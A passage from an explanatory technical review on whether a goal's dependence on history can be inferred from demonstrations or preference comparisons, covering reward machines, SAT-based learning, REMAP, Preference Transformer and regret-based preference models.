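| The visit and whether the person is carrying coffee | 4 | 2 | 2 |
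| The visit and all earlier visits, over ten decisions | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

The last row comes from counting histories. There is one possible history before the first decision, two before the second, four before the third, and so on up to 512 before the tenth, for a total of 1,023. Each history can be followed by either of two visits, so it has two unknown rewards, but we observe only one choice probability for it.

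The deadline in the last row doesn't reduce the ambiguity, although a deadline can reduce it for a Markov reward that stays the same over time. A reward that depends on the whole history can also depend on how many steps have passed. The potential can therefore be zero for every history at the end of the task and take any value before that.

### Markov behaviour from a history-dependent reward

A demonstrator whose choices ignore the past might still have a reward that depends on it. Start with any Markov reward r(s, a) and any function v of the history, and define

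r′(h, a) = r(s, a) + v(h) − γ · (expected v of the next history).

As with shaping, every action after history h gains the same amount of value, so the choice probabilities still depend only on the current state.

Suppose someone in the hallway doesn't care where they go, so their reward is always 0 and they visit each place half the time. Let v be −1 when they are carrying coffee and 0 when they aren't. When they are empty-handed, the new reward is 0.9 for a coffee visit and 0 for an office visit. When they are carrying coffee, it is −0.1 for a coffee visit and −1 for an office visit. These rewards depend on the past, but someone who had them would still visit each place half the time, whatever they had done before.

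Now suppose someone locks the office, so that anyone who tries to go there ends up back in the hallway with whatever they were holding. The indifferent person still picks each destination half the time. But a person with the history-dependent reward who has a cup chooses the coffee machine 71% of the time, because they get −0.1 for going to the coffee machine and −1 for trying the office, and will be holding a cup afterwards either way.

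The two people behave differently once the hallway changes because r′ contains an expected value that is correct only for the old hallway. If the reward instead depended on how the memory actually changed, a failed trip to the office would also earn −0.1, and the person would remain indifferent. The pickup reward failed for the same reason when the coffee machine broke. Cao and colleagues draw this distinction for Markov rewards in general.

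An observer who sees a soft-optimal demonstrator's full state can rule out a Markov reward if the demonstrator's choices vary with the past. If they don't, the observer can't rule out a history-dependent reward by watching longer in the same environment.

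## When do demonstrations reveal the memory, and how long must they be?

A single pair of histories can be enough to show that a goal involves memory. A Markov reward determines a single soft-optimal policy, so a demonstrator with such a reward has the same action probabilities every time it returns to a state. Two histories form a distinguishing pair if they end in the same state but are followed by different action probabilities, which no Markov reward can explain. In the hallway, for example, the person goes to the office more often after a coffee visit than after an office visit, so these two histories form a distinguishing pair.

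This test assumes that the observer sees the full state and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, with a fixed temperature and no deadline. If any of these assumptions fails, a demonstrator with a Markov reward can also produce distinguishing pairs.

### How a Markov reward can produce a distinguishing pair

Perfectly optimal demonstrators can break ties in any way. If the person in the hallway gets the same reward for both visits and never makes mistakes, every plan is optimal, including strict alternation between the coffee machine and the office. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that each Markov reward determines a list of best actions for each state, and that a policy that ignores the past is optimal exactly when it keeps to the list. A demonstrator that picks from the list according to what it did earlier earns just as much. So if a perfectly optimal demonstrator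 takes different actions in the same state, the observer learns only that any Markov reward that fits must make those actions equally good. Soft-optimal demonstrators don't have this freedom, because they choose equally good actions equally often.

Deadlines cause a different problem. When the observer can see the cup, the reward for delivery is Markov. An empty-handed person with this reward fetches coffee 61.3% of the time if the task never ends, but only 50% of the time on the last step before a deadline, when it is too late to deliver anything. A short history and a long one that both end empty-handed could therefore form a distinguishing pair, even though the reward needs no memory. If every recording has the same deadline, the observer can avoid this by comparing only histories of the same length, because the demonstrator then has the same number of steps left after each.

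Comparing histories of the same length also helps if the temperature drifts with time, for example because the demonstrator gets tired. It doesn't help if the temperature depends on what happened, as it would if carrying coffee made the demonstrator careless.

Sometimes the observer can rule out tiredness from the size of the change. Both visits in the hallway lead back to the same place, so under a Markov reward the person would choose the visit with the higher reward more than half the time, however tired they became. In the record, the person chooses the office more than half the time after coffee and less than half the time after an office visit. But in larger environments tiredness can reverse a preference, because a demonstrator that expects to make mistakes is better off avoiding routes where mistakes lose more reward.

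### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Finding a distinguishing pair shows that the goal depends on the past, but the goal may still depend on the past if the observer finds none. For example, the history-dependent parts of a reward can cancel out, as they did for the person who seemed not to care where they went. That reward was contrived, but some natural goals are also hard to detect.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through a Markov reward. In one version, a task is a set of acceptable policies that each depend only on the current state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy does worse.

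Their simplest example of a task that no Markov reward expresses is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. Each is Markov, since it takes the same action in every cell. But if a Markov reward makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal from every cell, then left and up are both optimal actions in every cell. An agent that zigzags between them is therefore optimal too, although it fails the task.

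The same thing happens with only two states and two actions, if the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

Suppose the person in the hallway wants to be consistent. They get a reward of 1 for going to the same place as last time and 0 for switching. If they start with the coffee machine and never make mistakes, the record is c, c, c, …. A Markov reward for coffee visits also explains this record perfectly. But if someone sent the person to the office once, they would keep going to the office, while a robot with the coffee reward would return to the coffee machine.

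If this person is soft-optimal at temperature 1, the memory shows up in their behaviour almost immediately. Repeating the last visit is always worth exactly 1 more than switching, so they repeat it 73% of the time. They go to the office 27% of the time after coffee and 73% of the time after the office, which is a distinguishing pair. Noise helps because it takes the demonstrator into situations that a perfect demonstrator would avoid.

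Recording the perfect demonstrator on more days wouldn't help in the same way. Even if they started with the office on some days and the coffee machine on others, an indifferent person who never made mistakes could do the same.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* adds the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy. Someone watching a player who follows it perfectly therefore couldn't tell whether the player wanted to be unpredictable or didn't care which move they made.

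It isn't clear how common such goals are. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real goals are inexpressible.

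Abel and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given task. It uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the acceptable policies from those that differ from them by a single action. This requires knowing which policies are acceptable. A designer knows this, but an observer usually doesn't, because a demonstration shows only one acceptable policy.

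Demonstrations from a second environment can help reveal the memory. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a Markov reward can express the task in each of several environments separately, but no single Markov reward can express it in all of them. An observer might then be able to explain the record from each environment with a different Markov reward, but find no single one that explains all the records.

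A richer description of the state removes the difficulty, as it does for any history-dependent goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues later showed how to construct such a state for one of their counterexamples. For the consistent person in the hallway, adding the last place they visited is enough.

### From distinguishing pairs to a machine

Once a distinguishing pair has ruled out a Markov reward, the observer still has to work out what the demonstrator remembers. Besides behaviour, most earlier methods for learning reward machines needed either access to the rewards or memory states, or an oracle that could answer questions about the machine. The method in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) needs only the history policy, a known labelling of the states and a model of how the world works.

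The history policy records the past as a sequence of labels, so each distinguishing pair consists of two label sequences that must have led to different memory states.

In the patrol task, for example, a robot that has gone from room A to room B heads for C. If it has then reached C and slipped back into B, it heads for D. The sequences (A, B) and (A, B, C, B) must therefore end in different memory states.

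Shehab and colleagues turn these facts into a problem for a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values of true-or-false variables that meet every constraint, or proves that none exist. Each variable stands for one possible transition, such as "label B moves the memory from state 1 to state 2". With four memory states and four labels, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 variables.

One group of constraints requires each combination of memory state and label to lead to exactly one next memory state. The others come from the behaviour and require the two label sequences in each distinguishing pair to lead to different memory states.

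In the hallway, histories of at most two visits provide enough constraints to rule out all but one of the 16 tables.

When the observer doesn't know the number of memory states, the method starts with one and adds another each time the solver fails. The first attempt tests for a Markov reward. With only one memory state, all histories lead to that state, so a single distinguishing pair makes the solver fail.

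The solver returns the memory's transitions but not its rewards. Given the transitions, finding the rewards is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem in the product process, although the ambiguity from shaping the memory states remains.

Shehab and colleagues often add an assumption they call non-stuttering. If a label moves the memory into some state, reading the same label again leaves it there. For a patrol, the number of steps the robot spends in a room therefore doesn't matter. Histories that differ only in such repetitions become interchangeable, which reduces the number of distinguishing pairs in the four-room patrol from 168,341 to 7,264. The solver finds the same machines with or without the assumption.

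But this assumption rules out goals that depend on counts or durations. A machine that distinguishes one cup of coffee from two violates it, as does one that tracks how long ago a patient took a pill. An observer should make the assumption only if they have an independent reason to think that repetition and duration don't matter to the demonstrator.

### Why histories of a fixed length are enough

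Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u_max² are enough to settle the transitions, where |S| is the number of world states and u_max is an upper limit, known to the observer, on the number of memory states. Without a sufficient length, a machine that fits all histories of up to ten steps might still fail on the eleventh, and if the same were true at every length, no amount of data would settle the transitions.

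The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a candidate machine fits every distinguishing pair up to that length but fails on a longer one. That is, two histories end in the same world state and the demonstrator chooses differently after each, but the candidate assigns them the same memory state.

If the true machine and the candidate run side by side while the demonstrator moves through the world, each moment is described by a world state and a memory state for each machine. There are at most |S| × u_max × u_max such combinations, so any history longer than that must repeat one.

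We can cut out everything between the two occurrences. The world is in the same state at both ends of the cut, so the shortened path is still possible. Each machine is also in the same memory state at both ends, so it finishes in the same memory state as on the original path. In the hallway, for example, the last two visits of c, o, c start and end with the person carrying coffee. If the candidate has only one memory state, its state doesn't change either, so we can shorten c, o, c to c.

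We can repeat this until neither history is longer than |S| × u_max². The shortened histories still end in the same world state, and the true machine still has different memory states after them. The demonstrator therefore still chooses differently, which makes them a distinguishing pair within the permitted length. But the candidate still assigns them the same memory state, which contradicts the assumption that it fits every pair within that length.

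So any machine with at most u_max memory states that fits the shorter histories also fits all longer ones. Once the observer has found its rewards, it is policy-equivalent to the true machine, though it may merge or split memory states where this doesn't affect behaviour.

The limit on memory is essential. Suppose someone in the hallway gets a reward of 1 for each office visit on their first 50 trips and for each coffee visit after that. Every trip counts towards the 50, wherever they go, so they can't hasten or delay the change. At temperature 1, they go to the office 73% of the time before the change and 27% afterwards. An observer who recorded only the first 50 trips would see Markov behaviour. A reward machine for this person needs 51 memory states, and an observer who allowed for that many would know from the theorem that 50 trips might not be enough.

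Two fully specified machines are easier to compare than a whole class of them. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* also runs two models side by side, but their hidden memory is in the world rather than in the reward. Its algorithm searches from the start for the nearest combination of memory states where the models predict different observations for some action. This gives the length of the shortest history that separates the models, or shows that none exists under the policy that produced the data. In one test with 1,001,000 combinations, the algorithm took 4.65 seconds to show that two models were equivalent.

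The same idea applies to rewards. Given two machines, each with its own reward, an observer could search the combinations of world state and memory states for the nearest one at which the two demonstrators would choose differently. For two candidate patrol machines, the observer would have to check at most 256 combinations.

A policy that never takes some actions can fail to reveal the memory, as the paper's main example shows. In a simple maze, an agent can wait or run, and only running reveals whether the world retains an earlier cue. An agent that always waits passes through every memory state without producing any evidence about the memory. Soft-optimal demonstrators take every action with some probability, but a nearly perfect one might take the informative action very rarely.

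### How long the histories are in practice

The theorem covers the worst case. In the experiments that Shehab and colleagues ran, much shorter histories were enough.

| Task | World states | Memory states | Sufficient length by the theorem | Length used | Distinguishing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol of four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 |
| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 |
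| Stacking blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 |

In the block-stacking task, a robot has to build three particular arrangements in order. The solver found two transition tables that fit, and both were renamings of the true one, as were the six it found for the four-room patrol. It also recovered the patrol with a hallway up to renaming. It solved each problem in less than three seconds.

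The theorem's bound is a poor guide to which tasks need longer histories. Adding the hallway to the patrol made the required histories longer, because the robot had to cross the hallway between rooms. The shortest label sequence that reaches the last memory state grew from three labels to five. But the bound fell from 256 to 144, because the new grid had fewer cells.

The bound grows with the square of the number of memory states, so it is especially loose for timers, which need many states. Tracking 90 seconds in one-second steps takes about 90 states. In a maze with 127 locations, the bound would then be about a million steps, or 12 days, although a few minutes of the right behaviour might be enough to reveal the timer.

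An observer who uses histories shorter than the bound needs another reason to think they are long enough. Shehab and colleagues point out that the observer can stop lengthening them once all the machines that still fit are policy-equivalent, for example because they are renamings of one another. The true machine always fits the exact history policy, so if it is among the candidates, the other machines that fit must then be equivalent to it.

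This argument only works if the candidates include machines as large as the true one. In the 50-trip example, the observer would find that a machine with one memory state fits all the records and is the only machine of that size, but it would be the wrong machine. If the observer allows more memory states than the true machine has, the solver also finds tables that split a state without changing behaviour. These aren't renamings of one another, so the observer would have to check whether they are policy-equivalent. The observer can therefore rely on counting renamings to decide when to stop only if they already know how many memory states there are.

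### When the observer doesn't know the labels

Someone watching the patrol might see which of the 16 cells the robot is in without knowing that the cells form four rooms. In their 2026 paper, Shehab and colleagues infer the rooms and the machine together. They add a variable for each combination of cell and label, which brings the patrol's total to 128. With the first cell's label fixed, there are 4³¹, or about 4.6 billion billion, ways to choose the other labels and the transitions.

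The sufficient length is still |S| × u_max². A cell's label depends only on the cell, so when the world is in the same state at both ends of a cut, the candidate machine's choice of labels doesn't matter.

The number of histories is a bigger obstacle than their length. At length 9, the patrol has about 382,000 histories and 414 million distinguishing pairs, which take up 24.76 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues grouped the pairs by the cell in which they end and gave the solver a sample of 5,000 from each group, or at most 80,000 in total. This sample was enough to reduce the solutions to the 36 renamings of the true labels and memory states. They got the same result when they rearranged the rooms into interlocking shapes.

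Since such a small sample was enough, most of the pairs must have been redundant. Shehab and colleagues therefore also developed a method that requests demonstrations only for histories likely to be useful. For the patrol, it starts with all 6,895 histories of length up to 6, which leave 1,152 solutions. It then samples some of these solutions and looks for pairs of longer histories that half of the sampled solutions assign to the same memory state and half to different ones. At each length, it selects the 250 pairs closest to this even split and requests the demonstrator's behaviour after each history.

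If the demonstrator would choose differently after the two histories, every candidate solution that assigns both histories the same memory state is wrong, so one answer can eliminate about half of the candidates. If it would choose the same way, even a well-chosen question eliminates no candidates, because different memory states can produce the same behaviour.

Shehab and colleagues ran this method 30 times on the patrol, with histories of up to 13 steps. When it sampled 200 solutions at each stage, 96.6% of the runs ended with only the 36 renamings, compared with 83.3% when it sampled 100. When they chose the questions at random instead, an average of 378 candidates remained at the same length.

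The method needed about 292,000 distinguishing pairs at length 13, compared with 414 million for the exhaustive method at length 9. It saved proportionally less time, taking 59 minutes on average compared with two hours. It spent about 39 of the 59 minutes solving the initial problem with histories of length 6.

The difference was larger in a warehouse task on a grid of the same size, where a robot carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point and avoids four dangerous cells. Shehab and colleagues started with histories of only three steps. These left more than 150,000 solutions, of which they kept 10,000. With 100 sampled solutions, all 15 runs reached the correct answer by length 12. Runs with random questions had made little progress even at length 20.

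### What the observer has to know exactly

Both sets of results assume that the observer knows the exact history policy. An observer with a finite record has to estimate it, and two estimated probabilities will almost always differ. Suppose the person in the hallway went to the office 63.2% of the time after one coffee visit and 62.9% of the time after two. If the solver treated these figures as exact, the two histories would be a distinguishing pair, and it would have to put them in different memory states, as if the person kept track of how many cups they had. Shehab and colleagues extend the 2025 method to finite sets of demonstrations, but the guarantee that histories of a given length suffice is for exact probabilities.

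An observer also needs more than a recording to learn what the demonstrator would do after a chosen history. If each step of a 13-step history has a one-in-three chance of occurring, the whole history occurs about once in 1.6 million attempts. An observer who can't put the demonstrator through that history would have to wait for it to occur many times to estimate how likely each next action is.

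## What do comparisons of trajectories add to demonstrations?

An observer can ask an evaluator (someone who has the goal) which of two trajectories is better. The trajectories can be any that are possible in the environment, so the observer doesn't have to wait for a rare history to occur, such as one in which the person spills their coffee.

### What comparisons identify

In the standard model, the evaluator adds up the discounted rewards along each trajectory to get its return, G, and prefers the first trajectory with probability

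1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂) / temperature)).

The probability that an evaluator prefers one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference between their returns. At temperature 1, someone who wants coffee delivered prefers "coffee, office" to "office, office" 71% of the time, because the returns are 0.9 and 0. With enough answers, the observer can calculate the difference in return from the percentage. From error-free comparisons, the observer could learn only the order of the returns, because an evaluator who never made mistakes would prefer "coffee, office" every time, and would still do so if each delivery earned 100.

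Skalse and colleagues prove how much each kind of comparison identifies when the reward is Markov. Logistic comparisons of complete trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined, as demonstrations do. If the evaluator also compares fragments this way, and fragments can start anywhere and have any length, the answers determine the reward for every transition that can happen. Error-free comparisons of fragments always leave the reward's scale undetermined, and in some environments they leave more undetermined. They may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random, because ranking three outcomes doesn't show whether the middle one is better than a gamble between the other two.

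Comparing short clips of behaviour can distinguish rewards that demonstrations can't. Suppose the evaluator compares two clips of an empty-handed person, one showing a single visit to the coffee machine and the other a single visit to the office. If the reward is for delivering coffee, neither clip gets any reward, and the evaluator prefers each half the time. If the reward is 0.9 for picking up a first cup, the evaluator prefers the coffee machine clip 71% of the time.

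Some of the clips need to differ in length. If they are all equally long, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which clip in a comparison is better, but it would give a robot a reason to prolong any task it could end.

### A test for memory

Take two equally long beginnings, p₁ and p₂, that end in the same state, and two continuations, q₁ and q₂, that are possible from there. If the reward is Markov, a beginning p of n steps followed by a continuation q has the return

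G(pq) = G(p) + γⁿG(q),

and G(q) is the same after either beginning. It follows that

G(p₁q₁) + G(p₂q₂) = G(p₁q₂) + G(p₂q₁),

because both sides contain each beginning once and each continuation once.

Suppose the person in the hallway starts empty-handed, the beginnings are c (coffee) and o (office), and the continuations are o and c. Of the four trajectories, only "coffee, office" earns any reward. The left side is therefore 0.9 and the right side is 0, which is impossible under a Markov reward.

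The observer can find this gap by asking the evaluator to compare two pairs of trajectories. The evaluator prefers "coffee, office" to "coffee, coffee" 71% of the time, but prefers "office, office" to "office, coffee" only 50% of the time. Under a Markov reward, the two percentages would be the same.

Deadlines can cause a false alarm with distinguishing pairs, but not here, because the evaluator is judging finished trajectories rather than planning. However, the test relies on the logistic curve. An evaluator who became less sensitive to differences as returns grew could produce a gap even if the reward were Markov.

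A second version of the test uses only the order of the returns. If the reward is Markov and q₁ beats q₂ after one beginning, it must also beat q₂ after any other beginning that ends in the same state. The beginnings don't even have to be equally long, because discounting shrinks the difference between the continuations without changing its sign. In the hallway, the order reverses:

| Beginning | Return if followed by "office, coffee" | Return if followed by "coffee, office" |
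| --- | --- | --- |
| coffee | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| office | 0 | 0.81 |

Whatever the shape of the curve, this reversal shows that the reward depends on the past, as long as the evaluator tends to prefer the higher return. The reversal may take many answers to detect, because at temperature 1 the evaluator prefers "coffee, office, coffee" to "coffee, coffee, office" only 52% of the time.

Comparisons can also reveal memory that demonstrations in the same environment cannot. For example, comparing a trajectory with a longer version of itself reveals the memory of the person who visited each place half the time despite getting 0.9 for fetching a first cup and losing 1 for taking it to the office. Adding an office visit to "coffee" lowers the return from 0.9 to 0, whereas adding one to "office" leaves it at 0. Under a Markov reward, the extra visit would change the return by the same amount in both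 cases.

### Counting the memory states

The same idea can be used to count memory states. The table shows the reward each continuation earns after each beginning, discounted from the start of the continuation.

| Beginning | o | c | o, c | c, o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| c, c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| c, o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

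The table has only two distinct rows, one for each memory state. Two beginnings can lead to the same memory state if and only if their rows agree for every possible continuation. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in automata theory. According to the theorem, the smallest automaton that does a given job has exactly as many states as the complete table has distinct rows. A finite table gives only a lower bound on the number of states, since a longer continuation might still separate two rows that look the same. In an environment with several world states, the observer should compare rows only for beginnings that end in the same world state.

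An evaluator's choices between continuations of the same beginning reveal differences within a row. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such rankings conditional preferences. It derives them from a broader preference that also compares plans across histories, such as the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one.

Conditional preferences may not reveal a memory state if the continuations being compared are all equally long. Suppose an evaluator has the block-stacking robot's reward, which is 1 per step after success and nothing after failure. Whether the robot had succeeded or failed, the evaluator would be indifferent between any two equally long continuations. The evaluator would prefer a longer continuation to a shorter one after success, but not after failure. The robot's behaviour could not reveal this difference.

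### What stays open

Comparisons of complete trajectories don't show how a return is divided among the steps. If the reward in the ten-decision hallway task may depend on the whole history, there are 2,046 unknown rewards. Comparing the 1,024 complete trajectories gives 1,023 independent differences in return, which leaves 1,023 free parameters, as many as demonstrations leave.

Comparing unfinished trajectories greatly narrows the possible rewards. If the evaluator compares only trajectories of equal length, at every length from one to ten, ten free numbers remain, one for each step. If they also compare trajectories of different lengths, none remain. The reward for each visit is then the change in return when that visit is added, after dividing out the discount.

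These counts assume that every trajectory starts at the beginning of the episode. A clip that starts in the middle is harder to interpret, because the observer may not know the memory state at that point. If the person is already carrying coffee, "office, coffee" is worth 1 and "coffee, office" is worth 0.9. If they are empty-handed, the values are 0 and 0.9. An observer who mixed both kinds of clip would get contradictory answers about what looked like the same pair, and might mistake the contradiction for noise. Showing the part of the episode before the clip would solve this, provided the evaluator watches it too.

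### Learning a whole machine from comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces REMAP, an algorithm that uses a table of beginnings and continuations to learn a complete automaton, which can be converted into a reward machine. REMAP is based on Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), which asks a teacher for the automaton's output after particular sequences. REMAP instead asks which of two sequences of labels the teacher prefers, or whether they are equally good.

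Each cell of the table starts as an unknown. When the teacher ranks two sequences equally, REMAP merges their unknowns; otherwise, it records which is larger. It extends the table until adding one label to any listed beginning leads to a row already in the table, and any two beginnings with the same row still match after the same label is added to both. The distinct rows then become the states of a candidate automaton, and a solver chooses outputs that agree with the recorded order.

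REMAP then shows the candidate to the teacher, who either accepts it or returns a sequence for which the candidate is wrong, with the correct output. Hsiung and colleagues prove that this process always ends with the smallest correct automaton. If that automaton has n states and k possible outputs, the teacher sees at most n + k − 1 candidates. The hallway would need at most four. Its automaton has three states, because this type of automaton attaches outputs to states and so needs a third state for "just delivered".

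The experiments covered 14 tasks in two grid worlds, such as delivering coffee and mail or collecting materials to build tools. REMAP always found the right machine. It needed about 0.21 × N × ln N comparisons when its table contained N different sequences, or roughly 1,460 for N = 1,000. In a second version, the teacher checks each candidate on randomly chosen sequences instead of ruling out every possible error. As the teacher checked more sequences, the proportion of runs that found the right machine approached 100%.

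This is a strong result, but it assumes a very capable teacher. The teacher must rank all sequences consistently, find errors in a proposed machine and state the exact reward the machine should have given. The algorithm needs exact rewards because rankings alone can't determine the size of a reward. In the experiments, the teacher was a program with access to the true machine. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

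The teacher also differs from an ordinary evaluator in that it ranks sequences by the automaton's final output rather than by total return. For the hallway, it would prefer "coffee, coffee, office", which ends with a delivery, to "coffee, office, coffee", which ends with an unrewarded visit. An evaluator who added up the discounted rewards would prefer the second. Anyone using REMAP with people would therefore have to ask them how good the last step was, given everything before it.

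*RLAF* (2025) works in the opposite direction, using a known automaton to generate preferences between segments of trajectories, for example by counting how many subtasks each segment completes. An agent then learns a reward from these preferences without human input. The paper proves that the resulting policy is close to optimal for the history-dependent goal, under assumptions that include consistent preferences and enough exploration. This suggests that comparisons can convey such a goal well enough to train an agent, but the method doesn't have to discover the memory, because the automaton already specifies it.

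### Does better prediction show that the goal has memory?

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict evaluators' judgements and let it use earlier steps as well as the current one. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) used a network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The network learned from the total return of each trajectory rather than from comparisons, and programs rather than people supplied these totals.

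In one of their five tasks, an agent had to collect a key before it could earn anything from a treasure. When predicting returns, the memoryless network had a mean squared error of 7.76, while the three networks with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. This is expected, since the programs' reward was known to depend on the key.

The network's hidden state separated "key" from "no key", but it also separated trajectories by where the agent had started, which made no difference to the reward. An observer who counted the clusters in this hidden state would have found more memory states than the true memory has.

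In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used human comparisons, which they made themselves. Their model gives each step a reward that depends on the history and a weight that depends on the entire clip, then compares the clips' weighted sums. They trained agents with the learned rewards and compared the results with those of two alternatives that weight all steps equally. The table shows average scores; higher is better.

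| Tasks | True task reward | Memoryless model | Model with memory and equal weights | Preference Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigating mazes | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Handling objects | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The middle columns cast doubt on whether the evaluators' goals involved memory. Adding memory alone helped only slightly in the mazes and worsened the scores for handling objects, so much of the improvement must have come from the weights or from other features of the network.

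A second experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. Kim, Park and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with a program that added up a Markov reward. The Preference Transformer still did well, although the goal now had no memory. They suggest that using the history helped the model learn a better-shaped reward, which is easier for an agent to learn from. Early and colleagues likewise found that, in two tasks, agents trained with the learned reward and hidden state did better than agents trained with the true ones, so a reward can evidently be useful for training without being accurate.

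Better prediction of people's answers would be more relevant than better training, but still not conclusive. A model with memory can represent any Markov reward by giving the past no weight, so it should fit at least as well given enough data. It might also fit better because the recorded state leaves out something the evaluator can see, or because the evaluator remembers some moments in a clip better than others. The four-trajectory test is more specific, since it checks a condition that every Markov reward must satisfy. Kim, Park and colleagues chose their clips at random, so few of the clips are likely to have formed the matching sets the test requires.

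The clearest case for memory in that paper comes from a task where the experimenters chose a goal that requires it. After 300 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip with the Preference Transformer's reward, but not with a memoryless one. The reward for this task has to depend on how many times the robot has rotated. But the model calculates each reward from a fixed number of recent steps, the same number as in a training clip, so it couldn't represent a goal that depends on anything earlier.

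### Reward or regret?

All of this assumes that evaluators add up rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge a segment by its regret, or how far it departs from the best possible decisions. The regret of an action is the value of acting optimally minus the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its actions.

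In one example, each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps both have a return of −2, even if one heads towards the goal and the other heads away from it. An evaluator who added up rewards would be indifferent, but the segment that heads away from the goal has more regret. Return and regret can also differ because of luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it is still a bad decision if the ticket cost more than its expected payout.

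Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. The policies they trained with the regret model also matched human interests better. This is good evidence that people don't simply add up rewards, although it comes from a single task with no randomness.

In the hallway, judging by regret removes one of the main advantages of comparisons. With the delivery reward, optimal behaviour has a value of 5.26 for someone carrying coffee and 4.74 for someone empty-handed. For an empty-handed person, a coffee visit has no regret and an office visit has a regret of 0.47, so an evaluator who judged by regret would prefer the coffee clip 62% of the time. The percentage would be the same with the pickup reward, because the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't change regret. Under the noise model that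 Topper and colleagues use, a demonstrator would choose between the two visits with the same probabilities, so comparing these two clips would add nothing to a demonstration.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and colleagues recover the full reward from comparisons based on summed reward, but they allow clips of any length. Knox and colleagues assume that the two clips in each pair are equally long, and show that comparisons based on summed reward can then fail to identify even the optimal policies, for instance when episodes can vary in length.

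Both tests for memory still work if evaluators judge by regret. Like reward, regret adds up over the steps, and if the reward is Markov, the regret of each action depends only on the current state. If we discount regret as we discount reward, the gap in the hallway is still exactly 0.9 and the order still reverses. But comparisons by regret don't reveal memory that has no effect on optimal choices, as in the example of the person who visited each place half the time.

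An observer who assumes the wrong account will learn the wrong reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people judge by regret but the observer assumes they judge by summed reward. The observer then learns the negative of regret, which the paper calls the optimal advantage. In the hallway, this "reward" is 0 for the right visit, −0.47 for going to the office empty-handed and −0.53 for fetching a second cup. A robot that maximised it would deliver coffee correctly. But if the coffee machine broke, the robot would keep going back to it for ever, as it would with the pickup reward.

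Observers may have some influence over which account is true. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge by summed reward or by regret without changing what they wanted. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but this requires already knowing the reward. Training people to use a particular method also worked well, and rewording the question helped in some settings. But when people applied their training to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the two accounts, possibly because they were tired.

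## Can memory in the goal be told from hidden facts about the world?

Demonstrations and comparisons can both show that something carries over from one moment to the next, but it may come from hidden facts about the world rather than from the goal. The observer may miss something the demonstrator sees, such as whether a door is locked. The demonstrator may see only part of the world and act on beliefs about the rest. An evaluator may judge trajectories without having seen everything that happened in them. In each case, a Markov reward can produce what looks like memory in the goal.

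### A lock instead of a cup

Suppose the person in the hallway has no interest in coffee and gets a reward of 1 for entering the office. The office door starts locked. Visiting the coffee machine unlocks it, and it locks again once the person has been inside. Going to the door while it is locked earns nothing. The person can see the lock, but the observer sees only which places the person visits.

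| Visit | Cup, before and after | Lock, before and after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coffee | empty, carrying | locked, unlocked | 0 |
| office | empty, empty | locked, locked | 0 |
| coffee | carrying, carrying | unlocked, unlocked | 0 |
| office | carrying, empty | unlocked, locked | 1 |

This reward is Markov because it depends only on the current state of the door and where the person goes. But the product process is the same as for the person who delivers coffee, with "locked" in place of "empty" and "unlocked" in place of "carrying". The soft Bellman equations contain only the rewards and the moves between the two states, so their solution is also the same. The person goes to the coffee machine with probability 0.613 when the door is locked, and to the office with probability 0.632 when it is unlocked. Every record is as likely for this person as for the one who delivers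 coffee, so an observer who only watches cannot tell them apart.

The same substitution works for any reward machine, because the product process is defined the same way whether the second half of each pair belongs to the demonstrator's goal or to a part of the world that the observer can't see.

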